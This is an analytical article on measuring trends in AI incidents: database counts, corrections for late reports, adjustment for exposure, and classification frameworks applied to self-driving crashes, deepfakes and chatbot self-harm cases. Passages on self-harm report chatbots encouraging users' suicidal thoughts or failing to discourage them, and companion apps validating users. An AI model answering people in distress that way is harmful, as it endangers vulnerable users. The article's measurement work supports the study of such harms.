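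Incidents also differ in size. Incident 1482 is a $13,000 extortion attempt against one man in Washington state using a cloned voice, while Incident 1824 involves a Taiwanese ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Each counts as one incident. Some events have no obvious boundaries, as Paeth and colleagues say of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to fraud accusations against thousands of families. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family. AIID records it as one, so its count is closer to the number of distinct news stories than to the number of people harmed.

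### How the entries get there

People submit news stories and other public documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AIID home page was 1828. The editors number incidents in order of entry, so this is roughly how many they have added, but the numbers don't indicate when the events took place.

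The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies mostly on software, which takes articles from a commercial news service, Event Registry, groups those about the same event, and sorts the events automatically. For example, it labelled a story about the funding of AI-enabled weapons a hazard because nobody had yet come to harm. The OECD site includes an explanation, marked as AI-generated, of why the software chose that label over the others, which include "complementary information" for updates on past incidents and "beneficial use". AIM had about 18,100 incidents and hazards by early October 2026, according to the OECD.

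AIM's total is about ten times AIID's, partly because AIM includes hazards and partly because its program can process far more local news than AIID's few editors can. So the ratio doesn't mean that AIID misses nine incidents out of ten. Both databases miss events that don't attract public attention.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. Since the tracker has no entries of its own, a trend that appears in both the tracker and AIID has only one source.

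Recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), and there were already more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. MIT finds that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share caused by AI that wasn't capable or robust enough has been falling.

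Booth also reported that AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025. That comparison needs more caution because it dates from January 2026, when the record for 2025 was far from complete. Between May and July 2026, AIID's editors added at least five political fakes from Kosovo alone that dated from August to December 2025. The classifier may have put some of these under malicious use rather than misinformation, but late reporting would produce this kind of small decrease in the latest year.

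### The counting identity

Any recorded total is the product of three quantities, which Abraham and colleagues warn that uncorrected counts mix together:

recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, two in every million do serious harm, and 5% of the harmful ones end up in a database. The database will gain 100 × 2 × 0.05 = 10 incidents. It would gain 20 if people used the chatbot twice as much, if each conversation were twice as likely to do serious harm, or if journalists found twice as large a share of the harmful conversations.

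The growth factors multiply in the same way. The 50% annual rise in AIID's incidents could occur if exposure grew by 50%, harm per exposure fell by 20% and the share reported rose by 25%, because 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.5. In that case AI would be getting safer per use. The rise could also occur if harm per exposure grew by 50% while exposure and the share reported stayed constant. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous per use. Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

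According to AIM's site, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to be getting more attention. The share is a useful check on media interest, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. The share could fall because reporters wrote more about AI companies' finances.

For recent months, the share reported has two parts:

share reported so far = share ever reported × share of those reports that have already arrived

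Delay correction estimates only how many more incidents from a given period, such as October, will eventually enter the database. It doesn't account for incidents that nobody will ever report, and adjusting for exposure or media attention requires separate data.

### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could raise the share of incidents that are reported and make that share more stable. But the laws passed so far cover a small part of the incidents in AIID, and little of what companies report will be public.

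Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

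California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These include deaths or injuries from a stolen model or from loss of control over one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes six months to recognise an incident could still report it on time.

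These reports go to authorities. Neither article of the EU Act creates a public register of incidents, and California exempts companies' reports from its public-records law. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, which might eventually provide a target series for the most dangerous failures, though a very sparse one. A fake celebrity endorsement made with a free tool, the kind of case that makes up much of AIID, would rarely qualify for reporting. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California has long required companies that test them to report every collision.

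McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share such data at scale doesn't yet exist. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define types of incident and seek a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its terms and thresholds, and advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have experience of sharing data. Nowcasts of AI harm still depend on the public databases and have to correct for late reports.

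### The reporting triangle

The standard tool for correcting for late reports is a table with one row for each month when incidents happened and one column for each length of delay. In this invented example, an analyst checks a database at the end of April, and every incident is added to it within three months or not at all.

| Month of event | Recorded same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Known so far | Corrected |
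|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 5 | 3 | | 18 | 20 |
| March | 10 | 5 | | | 15 | 20 |
| April | 20 | | | | 20 | 40 |

The filled cells form a triangle because the empty cells cover future dates. Incidents were steady and then doubled, but in the known totals they appear to fall from January to March and then recover.

To correct the totals, the analyst needs the delay distribution F(d), the share of incidents that arrive within a delay of d. Estimating it by pooling all the delays observed so far underestimates April's total. Of the 73 incidents in the table, 50 (68%) arrived in the same month, and dividing April's 20 by 0.68 gives 29, well short of 40.

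The pooled share is too high because of right truncation. An incident from April can be in the data only if somebody recorded it in April, so recent rows lack the incidents that take longer to record, and short delays are overrepresented in the pooled data. The bias gets worse when incidents are increasing, because a larger part of the data then comes from recent months, whose incidents have had little time to be recorded.

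The remedy is to compare only rows that have had the same time to fill. January is the only complete row, and 18 of its 20 incidents had arrived after two months, so F(2) = 90%. January and February together had 30 incidents after one month and 36 after two, a ratio of 30/36. January, February and March had 30 in the same month and 45 after one month, a ratio of 30/45. Multiplying back gives:

F(1) = 0.90 × 30/36 = 75%

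F(0) = 0.75 × 30/45 = 50%

The correction then divides each known total by the share that should have arrived:

estimated total = number known so far / F(time elapsed)

For April, the estimate is 20/0.5 = 40 incidents. The analyst can check this in May, when 25% of April's incidents, or ten, should be reported. If only three are, the assumed delays are wrong.

### Self-driving cars and the long tail

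A real triangle for AI incidents would be mostly empty, because the counts are so small. Abraham and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the delays. For self-driving cars they chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. It fitted better than the two alternatives they tried. The bell curve has a mean μ of 2.84 and a standard deviation σ of 2.59, in log days:

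F(d) = Φ( (ln d − 2.84) / 2.59 )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. After 30 days, ln 30 ≈ 3.40, so the value in brackets is 0.56/2.59 ≈ 0.22 and F is about 59%.

| Days since the incident | Share expected to have arrived | Total implied by 10 known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 27 |
| 30 | 59% | 17 |
| 90 | 74% | 14 |
| 182 | 82% | 12 |
| 365 | 88% | 11 |

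If ten incidents are known after 30 days, the estimated final count is therefore about 17. Even if the curve were exactly right, chance would typically make that estimate wrong by about 3.5 incidents.

The 59% applies to incidents that are all 30 days old. On the last day of a month, that month's incidents are between zero and 30 days old, and averaging F over those ages gives about 44%. Ten known incidents would then imply a total of about 23. Using the 30-day share instead would underestimate the month's total by a quarter.

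The fitted curve has a median delay of 17 days, but its mean is exp(2.84 + 2.59²/2) ≈ 490 days, almost three times the observed mean of 170. A few extremely long delays cause the difference. Abraham and colleagues discard delays of more than five years as invalid, and cutting off the fitted curve at five years reduces its mean to about 110 days. The mean depends so heavily on the cutoff that it is a poor test of the fit.

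A more practical problem is that Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months, because about 95% of observed delays are shorter than that. But their fitted curve implies that only 82% of incidents are reported within six months. If the curve is right, a month that has just passed the six-month cutoff is still missing almost a fifth of its incidents, and their method no longer corrects for them. The observed 95% may also be too high, because incidents with long delays may not have been reported yet (right truncation).

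The method also assumes that reporting delay is unrelated to severity. That seems unlikely, because a fatal crash makes the news the same day, while a minor one may surface only in a later lawsuit. If so, the incidents not yet reported are mostly minor, and scaling up last month's reported deaths by the same factor as all incidents would overestimate the death toll.

Months without any reports raise a further difficulty. Zero divided by 0.59 is still zero, however recent the month. This affects the self-driving record more than most, since AIID has no incidents at all for 57% of the months from July 2014 to February 2025. A better formula for sparse data adds the number of incidents one would expect to be missing:

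estimated total = number known so far + λ × (1 − F)

Here λ is the usual monthly number of incidents, about 0.6 for self-driving cars, and the formula assumes that incidents occur independently at that rate. After thirty days, a month with no known incidents gets an estimate of 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25, and a month with one gets 1.25, whereas simple division would give 1.7. The disadvantage is that the estimate depends partly on the past average, so it would be slow to reflect a sudden rise in crashes.

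### Deepfakes, and the delay after publication

Deepfake incidents seem to need much less correction. Before 2019 they often came to light years later, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day and the mean 17 days. Abraham and colleagues find that 97.7% of reports arrive within four months, compared with about 78% on the self-driving curve. They correct the counts for the latest four months, multiplying the newest month's count by at most five. With a median delay of one day, a month's count should need a factor of barely more than two, so a factor close to five would suggest that the delays had changed.

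These differences in delay also make it risky to apply a single correction to all AI incidents. As AI-generated video and voices grew to around half of AIID's entries, the database's typical delay must have shortened. A correction based on the older mix of incidents would now add too many.

The one-day median may still understate how long incidents take to reach the database. There are two delays, first until somebody publishes a report and then until an editor adds the incident. The Taiwanese scam ring allegedly began work in 2022. Prosecutors announced indictments on 2 September 2026, a news agency reported them that day, and AIID's entry is dated 14 November, 73 days later. The reporting-lag page listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* covers only the time from the incident to the first published report. Abraham and colleagues likewise subtract the incident date from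 the report date. If the report date is the date of publication, their correction leaves out the editors' delay.

The editors' delay can be long. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed, and found at least seven fake or manipulated videos and advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria. All were from 2023 or 2024, and most promoted medical products. Local media presumably covered them at the time, perhaps within a few days, but they were missing from AIID for well over a year.

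### Scaling up part of a year

Some analysts use a simpler correction that needs no delay distribution. They divide the year-to-date count by the fraction of a normal year's incidents that should have been recorded by then. If incidents occur evenly through the year, ten months should contain 10/12 of them, so a database with 200 incidents for January to October would have a projected full-year total of 200 × 12/10 = 240. By the same reasoning, 2025 should have ended at least 20% above 2024, because it had passed the 2024 total after ten months.

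This calculation allows for the two months still to come but treats the count for the first ten as complete. If a tenth of the incidents from those ten months have not yet been recorded, their total will be about 222, which puts the full year on track for about 267. An analyst can correct for both the remaining months and late reports by dividing the current count by the fraction of the eventual annual total that the database showed at the end of October in earlier years. In this example that fraction is 75%, and 200/0.75 is again about 267.

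Year-to-date scaling suits sparse data because a yearly total is less erratic than a monthly one. But it reacts slowly, and it mixes a nowcast of past months with a forecast of the remaining ones. If incidents surged in September, the method would spread the surge over the whole year.

Testing this method on past data requires the database as it existed at the time, because today's version already contains the late entries that the scaling is meant to allow for. AIID offers downloadable snapshots of its database. With a series of them, an analyst could recover both the right fraction for the scaling and a full reporting triangle that includes the editors' delay.

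### When editors change pace

All these corrections assume that reports will arrive as they did before. AIID's pace of work has clearly changed. Atherton (2025) listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) listed 108 for the following three months. The next two quarters added 109 and 148. From the start of August to mid-November 2026, the highest incident number rose by 210.

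| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | about 60 |

The count in this table rose by almost 80% in about a year, but the dates of the events suggest that AI harm did not rise at the same rate. Of the first 122 incidents added between May and July 2026, 119 have a date. Only 41 of those took place in those three months, while 31 took place earlier in 2026 and 47 in 2025 or before. Atherton warns that the clusters in this batch partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The Kosovo entries, for instance, came from a deliberate search back through local coverage after reports of AI-made videos around an election.

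Grouping incidents by the date of the event avoids the worst of this, but a delay correction can still be wrong if the speed of recording changes. In the invented triangle, half of each month's incidents were recorded in the same month. If the editors hired help and began to record 70% in the same month, a month with 40 incidents would show 28, and dividing by the old 50% would give 56. The nowcast would show a 40% rise in harm when only the speed of recording had changed. If the editors fell behind and recorded 35%, the same month would show 14 and the nowcast would be 28. In general, the nowcast equals the true count multiplied by the ratio of the actual share to the assumed one.

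An analyst can't detect the error from the newest month alone, because 28 early reports could result from more incidents or faster editors. The following month's reports help distinguish the two. If there were 56 incidents, about 14 more reports should arrive that month, whereas if the editors have only become faster, just 12 remain to arrive at any time. With numbers this small, the analyst may need several months of data to be confident.

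One response is to estimate the delays from recent months only, as Abraham and colleagues do for deepfakes by leaving out the period before 2021. This lets the correction adapt, but it leaves fewer incidents to estimate it from, and right truncation affects recent months most. They suggest, as future work, delay models that vary over time, which could allow for changes in editing or regulation.

A search like the one in Kosovo is harder to correct for, because it changes the share of incidents that ever get reported as well as the delay. Without the search, many of those incidents might never have entered the database, so analysts could not have predicted them from past reporting delays. The search also raises the count for Kosovo in 2025 but not for countries whose media nobody has searched. AIID could label each entry as coming from routine monitoring or a special search, so that analysts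 could see such changes and estimate delays from the routine entries alone.

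## Telling more harmful AI from more widely used AI

Even a complete count of AI incidents can mislead people about danger. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two cases for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give a bad answer, and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Part of the sixfold rise therefore came from increased attention. Cases about individual people only tripled, and the paper estimates that the number of conversations in which people sought help with such thoughts also tripled.

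Two methods published in 2026 are meant to separate how dangerous AI is from how much it is used and how much attention it gets. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for one narrow question at a time. Abraham and colleagues use a regression to adjust incident counts for exposure and attention, then place each type of incident in a phase, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. Three people, including McGregor, worked on both papers, so agreement between the methods is not independent confirmation.

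### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues begin with what they call a monitoring question, which specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

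Exposure counts only the conversations in which the harm could occur, such as those with suicidal users. If the analyst divided harm by all chatbot conversations, the measured rate of harm would fall whenever millions of people began asking for recipes, even if the answers to suicidal users stayed just as bad.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

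1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do for self-driving cars.
2. Several partial sources, or proxies, together give an estimate.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. For harm, the number of cases recorded in an incident database is usually only a minimum for the true number.

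Exposure is normally harder to estimate than the number of incidents, even for self-driving cars. American companies reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but nobody publishes the miles driven in each calendar year. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated Waymo's total mileage from its announcements, then scaled it up to the whole industry in two ways. One assumed that Waymo drove 49% of the industry's miles, and the other assumed 68%, its share of crash reports. The average of the two results was 187 million miles, compared with 57 million for 2024, so the estimated crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

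Using a share of crashes to estimate a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its rivals, which is close to what the analyst wants to find out. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this assumption, though. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the 49% figure and about 7.5 using only the 68% figure, both below 9.4.

### From two trends to four categories

The two trends place each question in a grid:

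| Category | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady | Continue the current strategy |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question is Unclassifiable. The category names suggest causes that can't be established from the grid. Harm per exposure can fall because the newest users are at lower risk than earlier users, and not only because safeguards are working, which is how Mengesha and colleagues read "Mitigating".

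### Chatbots and self-harm

No source counts the conversations in the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues assembled an estimate in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
2. OpenAI's share of visits to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing by that share gives the American users of all chatbots, from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
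3. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that 60% of the answers in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

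Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to (4/2.4)/3 ≈ 0.56 of its earlier level. This puts the question in the Mitigating cell. (Mengesha and colleagues invert the division, writing it as 3/1.7, but draw the right conclusion.)

To allow for uncertainty, they simulate the four estimates many times. The analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor u, and the computer draws values so that 95% of them lie between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Here u is 2 for both harm estimates and 1.5 for both exposure estimates. Each draw gives two trends:

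exposure trend = ln(E₂/E₁)

trend in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

H is harm, E is exposure, and the numbers mark the two years. A trend within 0.05 of zero (roughly 5%) counts as flat, and a draw with a flat trend counts as Unclassifiable.

The result can be checked by hand. The trend in harm per exposure is 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59. An uncertainty factor u corresponds to a standard deviation of ln(u)/1.96, which is 0.354 for harm and 0.207 for exposure. The standard deviation of the trend is √(2 × 0.354² + 2 × 0.207²) ≈ 0.58, so the estimated fall is about one standard deviation from zero. If the trend follows a bell curve, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and is flat in the rest.

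Mengesha and colleagues then apply a penalty for doubt about the direction. They subtract the smaller share from the larger, treat the resulting 69% as classifiable, and divide it between the two categories in the ratio 82 to 14. This gives 59% Mitigating, 10% Escalating and 31% Unclassifiable. Their simulation gave 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%.

The 58.6% is easy to misread because it includes the penalty. Without it, the paper's own assumptions give about an 82% chance that harm per exposure fell. The self-driving crash rate fell by about the same amount, but the result was 91% Mitigating because official crash filings justified an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for harm.

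### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers. When they divide harm by exposure again, most of the inputs cancel. If the true share of users in distress were 0.3% rather than 0.15% in both years, both harm and exposure would double and the ratio would stay at 0.56. The ratio depends almost entirely on the share of bad answers, which was 60% throughout 2024. If use grew in a straight line during 2025, about 44% of that year's conversations took place by July, 20% in August and September, and 36% from October:

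0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

The main finding is therefore a drop from 60% to 33%, with both numbers taken from one company's tests of its own product. The simulation doesn't account for this. It draws harm and exposure independently, even though an error in the number of users would affect both equally.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes those tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging self-harm. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is therefore probably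 much too high, and it doesn't measure how many people were injured because it counts only inadequate answers.

The ratio between old and new models' error rates can still be accurate despite such problems if the tests exaggerate both rates by the same factor. OpenAI's estimate that inadequate answers fell by 65% in actual use gives some support to the improvement between August and October, since it is close to the 60% drop in tests, from 20% to 8%. Other tests showed less progress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on prompts about the intent to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11% on requests for instructions.

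The 60% for earlier models is harder to support. Clinicians who rated 630 answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model. GPT-4o therefore gave undesired answers about twice as often (1/0.48 ≈ 2.1), whereas Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply 7.5 times as often (60/8). The tests used different conversations, so the two ratios don't strictly conflict, but the choice between them matters a great deal.

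Applying OpenAI's numbers to every chatbot is an even larger assumption. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, and companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, tend to validate what users say. Suppose that OpenAI's models improved as described while all other chatbots, with about 35% of use in 2025, stayed at 60%. The share of bad answers in 2025 is then:

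0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 43%

Harm per exposure falls only to 0.43/0.60 ≈ 0.71 of its 2024 level, and the number of harmful conversations in 2025 becomes 5.1 million. The table also includes a pessimistic reading of the clinicians' ratings, in which every chatbot was as bad as GPT-4o until October 2025 and then gave 52% fewer bad answers. The uncertainty factors stay the same throughout.

| Assumption | Harm per exposure, relative to 2024 | Growth in total harm | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
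|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 | 1.7x | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Other chatbots did not improve | 0.71 | 2.1x | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Answers improved only in October, by 52% | 0.81 | 2.4x | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Harm per exposure falls in all three cases, so the direction of the change is fairly robust. But under either changed assumption, the most likely label is Unclassifiable.

The incident databases can't show whether AI became more harmful or only more widely used. The 12 AIID entries for 2025 have an estimated harm count between 10,014 and 110,025, but almost all of that comes from two of the broader stories, including the one about OpenAI's statement. In the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. Their procedure is to report no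 trend when either period has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

### Safer per use, more harm in total

Total harm can rise even as harm per exposure falls, if exposure grows fast enough. For example, a chatbot can become much safer in each conversation while more people get a harmful answer. If exposure tripled, harm per exposure would have to fall to a third of its earlier level to keep total harm steady.

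Which figure is useful depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to rely on a chatbot for support needs the risk per conversation, while a crisis service planning its staffing needs the total harm. Mengesha and colleagues warn that harm can be large and growing even when the label is Mitigating. They also say a full analysis would subtract any harm AI prevents, such as crashes human drivers would have caused.

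Comparing whole years can also give the wrong impression of the present. On the published assumptions, harmful conversations numbered about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%). They rose to roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The annual total rose by two-thirds, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number was close to its January 2024 level, despite a sevenfold increase in users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike that reverses within a period. This is a serious limitation for a nowcast, since the latest months matter most.

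Even this more hopeful picture holds only if other chatbots improved along with ChatGPT. If they had stayed at 60%, the December figure would be about 100,000 a week, more than three times the January 2024 level.

### Why attacks and scams are unclassifiable

A chatbot company's data includes, at least roughly, the people who write to the chatbot in distress, but attackers don't report how many people they target, and their failed attempts often go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore decided that the evidence could not support any classification for two kinds of deliberate harm.

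One question was how many large financial firms suffer data breaches by criminals using AI. Mengesha and colleagues used yearly breach data from the telecoms company Verizon to compare the 12 months to October 2024 with the 12 months after. Breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, but breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the firm's size in most of the sector's cases (648 in the first year and 892 in the second). The apparent fall at large firms could easily be due to which cases had a recorded size, or which organisations gave Verizon data that year. No source separates breaches that involved AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use it.

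Nobody knows the exposure, which is the number of attacks, including those that failed. An analyst could count potential targets instead, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide. But the number of firms barely changes from year to year, so any change in breaches would look like a change in harm per exposure. Depending on which Verizon figure the analyst chose, AI-assisted attacks would seem to have become 57% less harmful or 40% more harmful.

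Deepfake investment scams raise the same difficulty. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare because the 2025 report was the first to give AI its own section. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues found exposure figures only from security companies, such as a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes between 2023 and 2024 and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres the following year. These cover different periods and kinds of fraud.

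Mengesha and colleagues think the number of scam attempts probably grew faster than the number of victims, which would make the category Mitigating. But if exposure means the number of Americans online, which has been stable since 2023, a rise of about 50% in complaints would make it Escalating. Both could be true, because each attempt may be less likely to succeed while each person faces more attempts. Abstaining seems right here because there is no measurement of the number of attempts.

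### Six phases of an incident type

Abraham and colleagues ask a broader question, namely what stage a type of harm has reached. They define six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents are sporadic, and the rate per exposure is very low.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents increase faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist yet.
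4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate per exposure has settled at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A type of harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working. Each phase has a suggested policy, ranging from monitoring in the early phases to mandatory reporting and audits in the later ones. The computer assigns a phase based on how far the adjusted risk is from its long-run average and whether it has been rising over the past three months. Neither measure directly tests whether controls work, so a label containing "mitigated" describes the level and trend of the adjusted risk.

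Abraham and colleagues want a panel of experts to declare the phase, with the statistics as one input. This is sensible, because the statistical phases for self-driving cars hardly matched those from official collision records.

### GitHub stars as exposure, searches as attention

Their deepfake case covers the 296 incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. After correcting the latest months for late reports, Abraham and colleagues fitted this regression:

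ln(expected incidents) = a + b₁·t + b₂·t² + b₃·searches + ln(tool index)

Here t is time. The searches variable is worldwide Google interest in the word "deepfake", which stands for attention. The tool index stands for exposure. It adds up the stars that eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects have received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each star loses half its weight every 24 months. The regression fixes the coefficient of the tool index at one, so if the index doubles, the expected number of incidents doubles too. The adjusted risk for a month is then:

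excess risk = ln(recorded incidents / expected incidents)

A star is a bookmark, so it is a weak measure of use. Someone can star a program without running it, and a fraudster who pays for a face-swapping website may never visit GitHub. Stars also come from an unusual group of people. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, a page of data on one of the eight projects, its instructions warn that installation requires technical skills. Roop had 29,760 stars in May 2025, although its developer had abandoned it. Abraham and colleagues write that the eight projects have millions of stars between them, but eight projects with as many stars as Roop would have only about 240,000.

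Search interest is a more natural measure of attention, but it also reflects other things. Some people search for "deepfake" because they want to make one, and those searches are closer to a measure of exposure. Real incidents also cause searches, as the fake images of Taylor Swift did in January 2024, so adjusting for searches can remove part of the harm the analyst wants to measure. Google Flu Trends had the reverse problem, because its designers treated searches as signs of illness when some had other causes.

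The estimated effect of attention is large but uncertain. When search interest rises by one standard deviation, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, the expected number of incidents rises by 88%, but the p-value is 0.121, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Abraham and colleagues keep the adjustment for attention anyway, which seems reasonable, but we can't tell from the regression how much of the growth in deepfake incidents was due to publicity.

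The terms in t and t² let the expected number follow the general growth in incidents, so excess risk only measures whether a month lies above or below that curve. If deepfakes became steadily more harmful per use, the curve would absorb much of the change. Positive excess risk therefore doesn't show that harm per exposure is higher than it was in 2017.

### The break in March 2022

Abraham and colleagues then used an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different averages and penalizes each extra segment. It placed the main break in March 2022. Excess risk had been below its average for the previous five years, and over the next 43 months it averaged 0.43 standard deviations above. The raw count did not surge until 2023, and they present this delay as evidence that adjustment reveals a change in risk before the raw count does.

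They link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop's GitHub project dates from 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's from 17 August 2023 (Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion*), 14 and 17 months after the break. A program can circulate before it has a GitHub page, but Abraham and colleagues' own list of tools records a "2023 viral explosion" for Roop. The two programs may well have contributed to the surge in the raw count, but they can't explain a change in early 2022.

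The break could be partly an artefact of the method. When incidents stay near zero for years and then jump, a smooth curve fitted to them tends to be too high before the jump and too low after it. Excess risk then changes from negative to positive even without a separate change in danger.

The date also depends on the algorithm's settings. When Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly the weight given to old stars declines, the main break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. With a lower penalty, the algorithm found five segments instead of three, and excess risk did not rise above its average until the segment that began in January 2023, much closer to the surge in the raw count. They prefer three segments because that number appeared under half of the penalties they tried. Most of these variations show higher risk after 2022 than before, but they don't support a precise date.

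For a nowcast, the label for the latest months matters more than the date of the break, and it is even less stable:

| Segments | Set of phases | Latest segment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Simplified set of three | March 2022–September 2025 | Endemic Unmitigated |
| Three | Full set of six | March 2022–September 2025 | Endemic Mitigated |
| Five | Full set of six | February–September 2025 | Rare Mitigated |

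Abraham and colleagues use the first label in their main text because no outside measure has been shown to produce a lasting reduction in the risk of deepfakes. Yet the last label, "Rare", applies to months with an average of 13.2 incidents, the highest of any segment. The expected number of incidents had also risen, partly because the tools had received more stars. They leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the tool index grew faster than the incidents.

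Their analysis of policies uses even less data. They compared excess risk in the three months before and after 22 events and found a large, statistically significant fall after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020. They conclude that platforms can suppress deepfakes where international agreements can't. But the AIID recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so a three-month window would average less than one. The conclusion may be right, but so few incidents can't support it.

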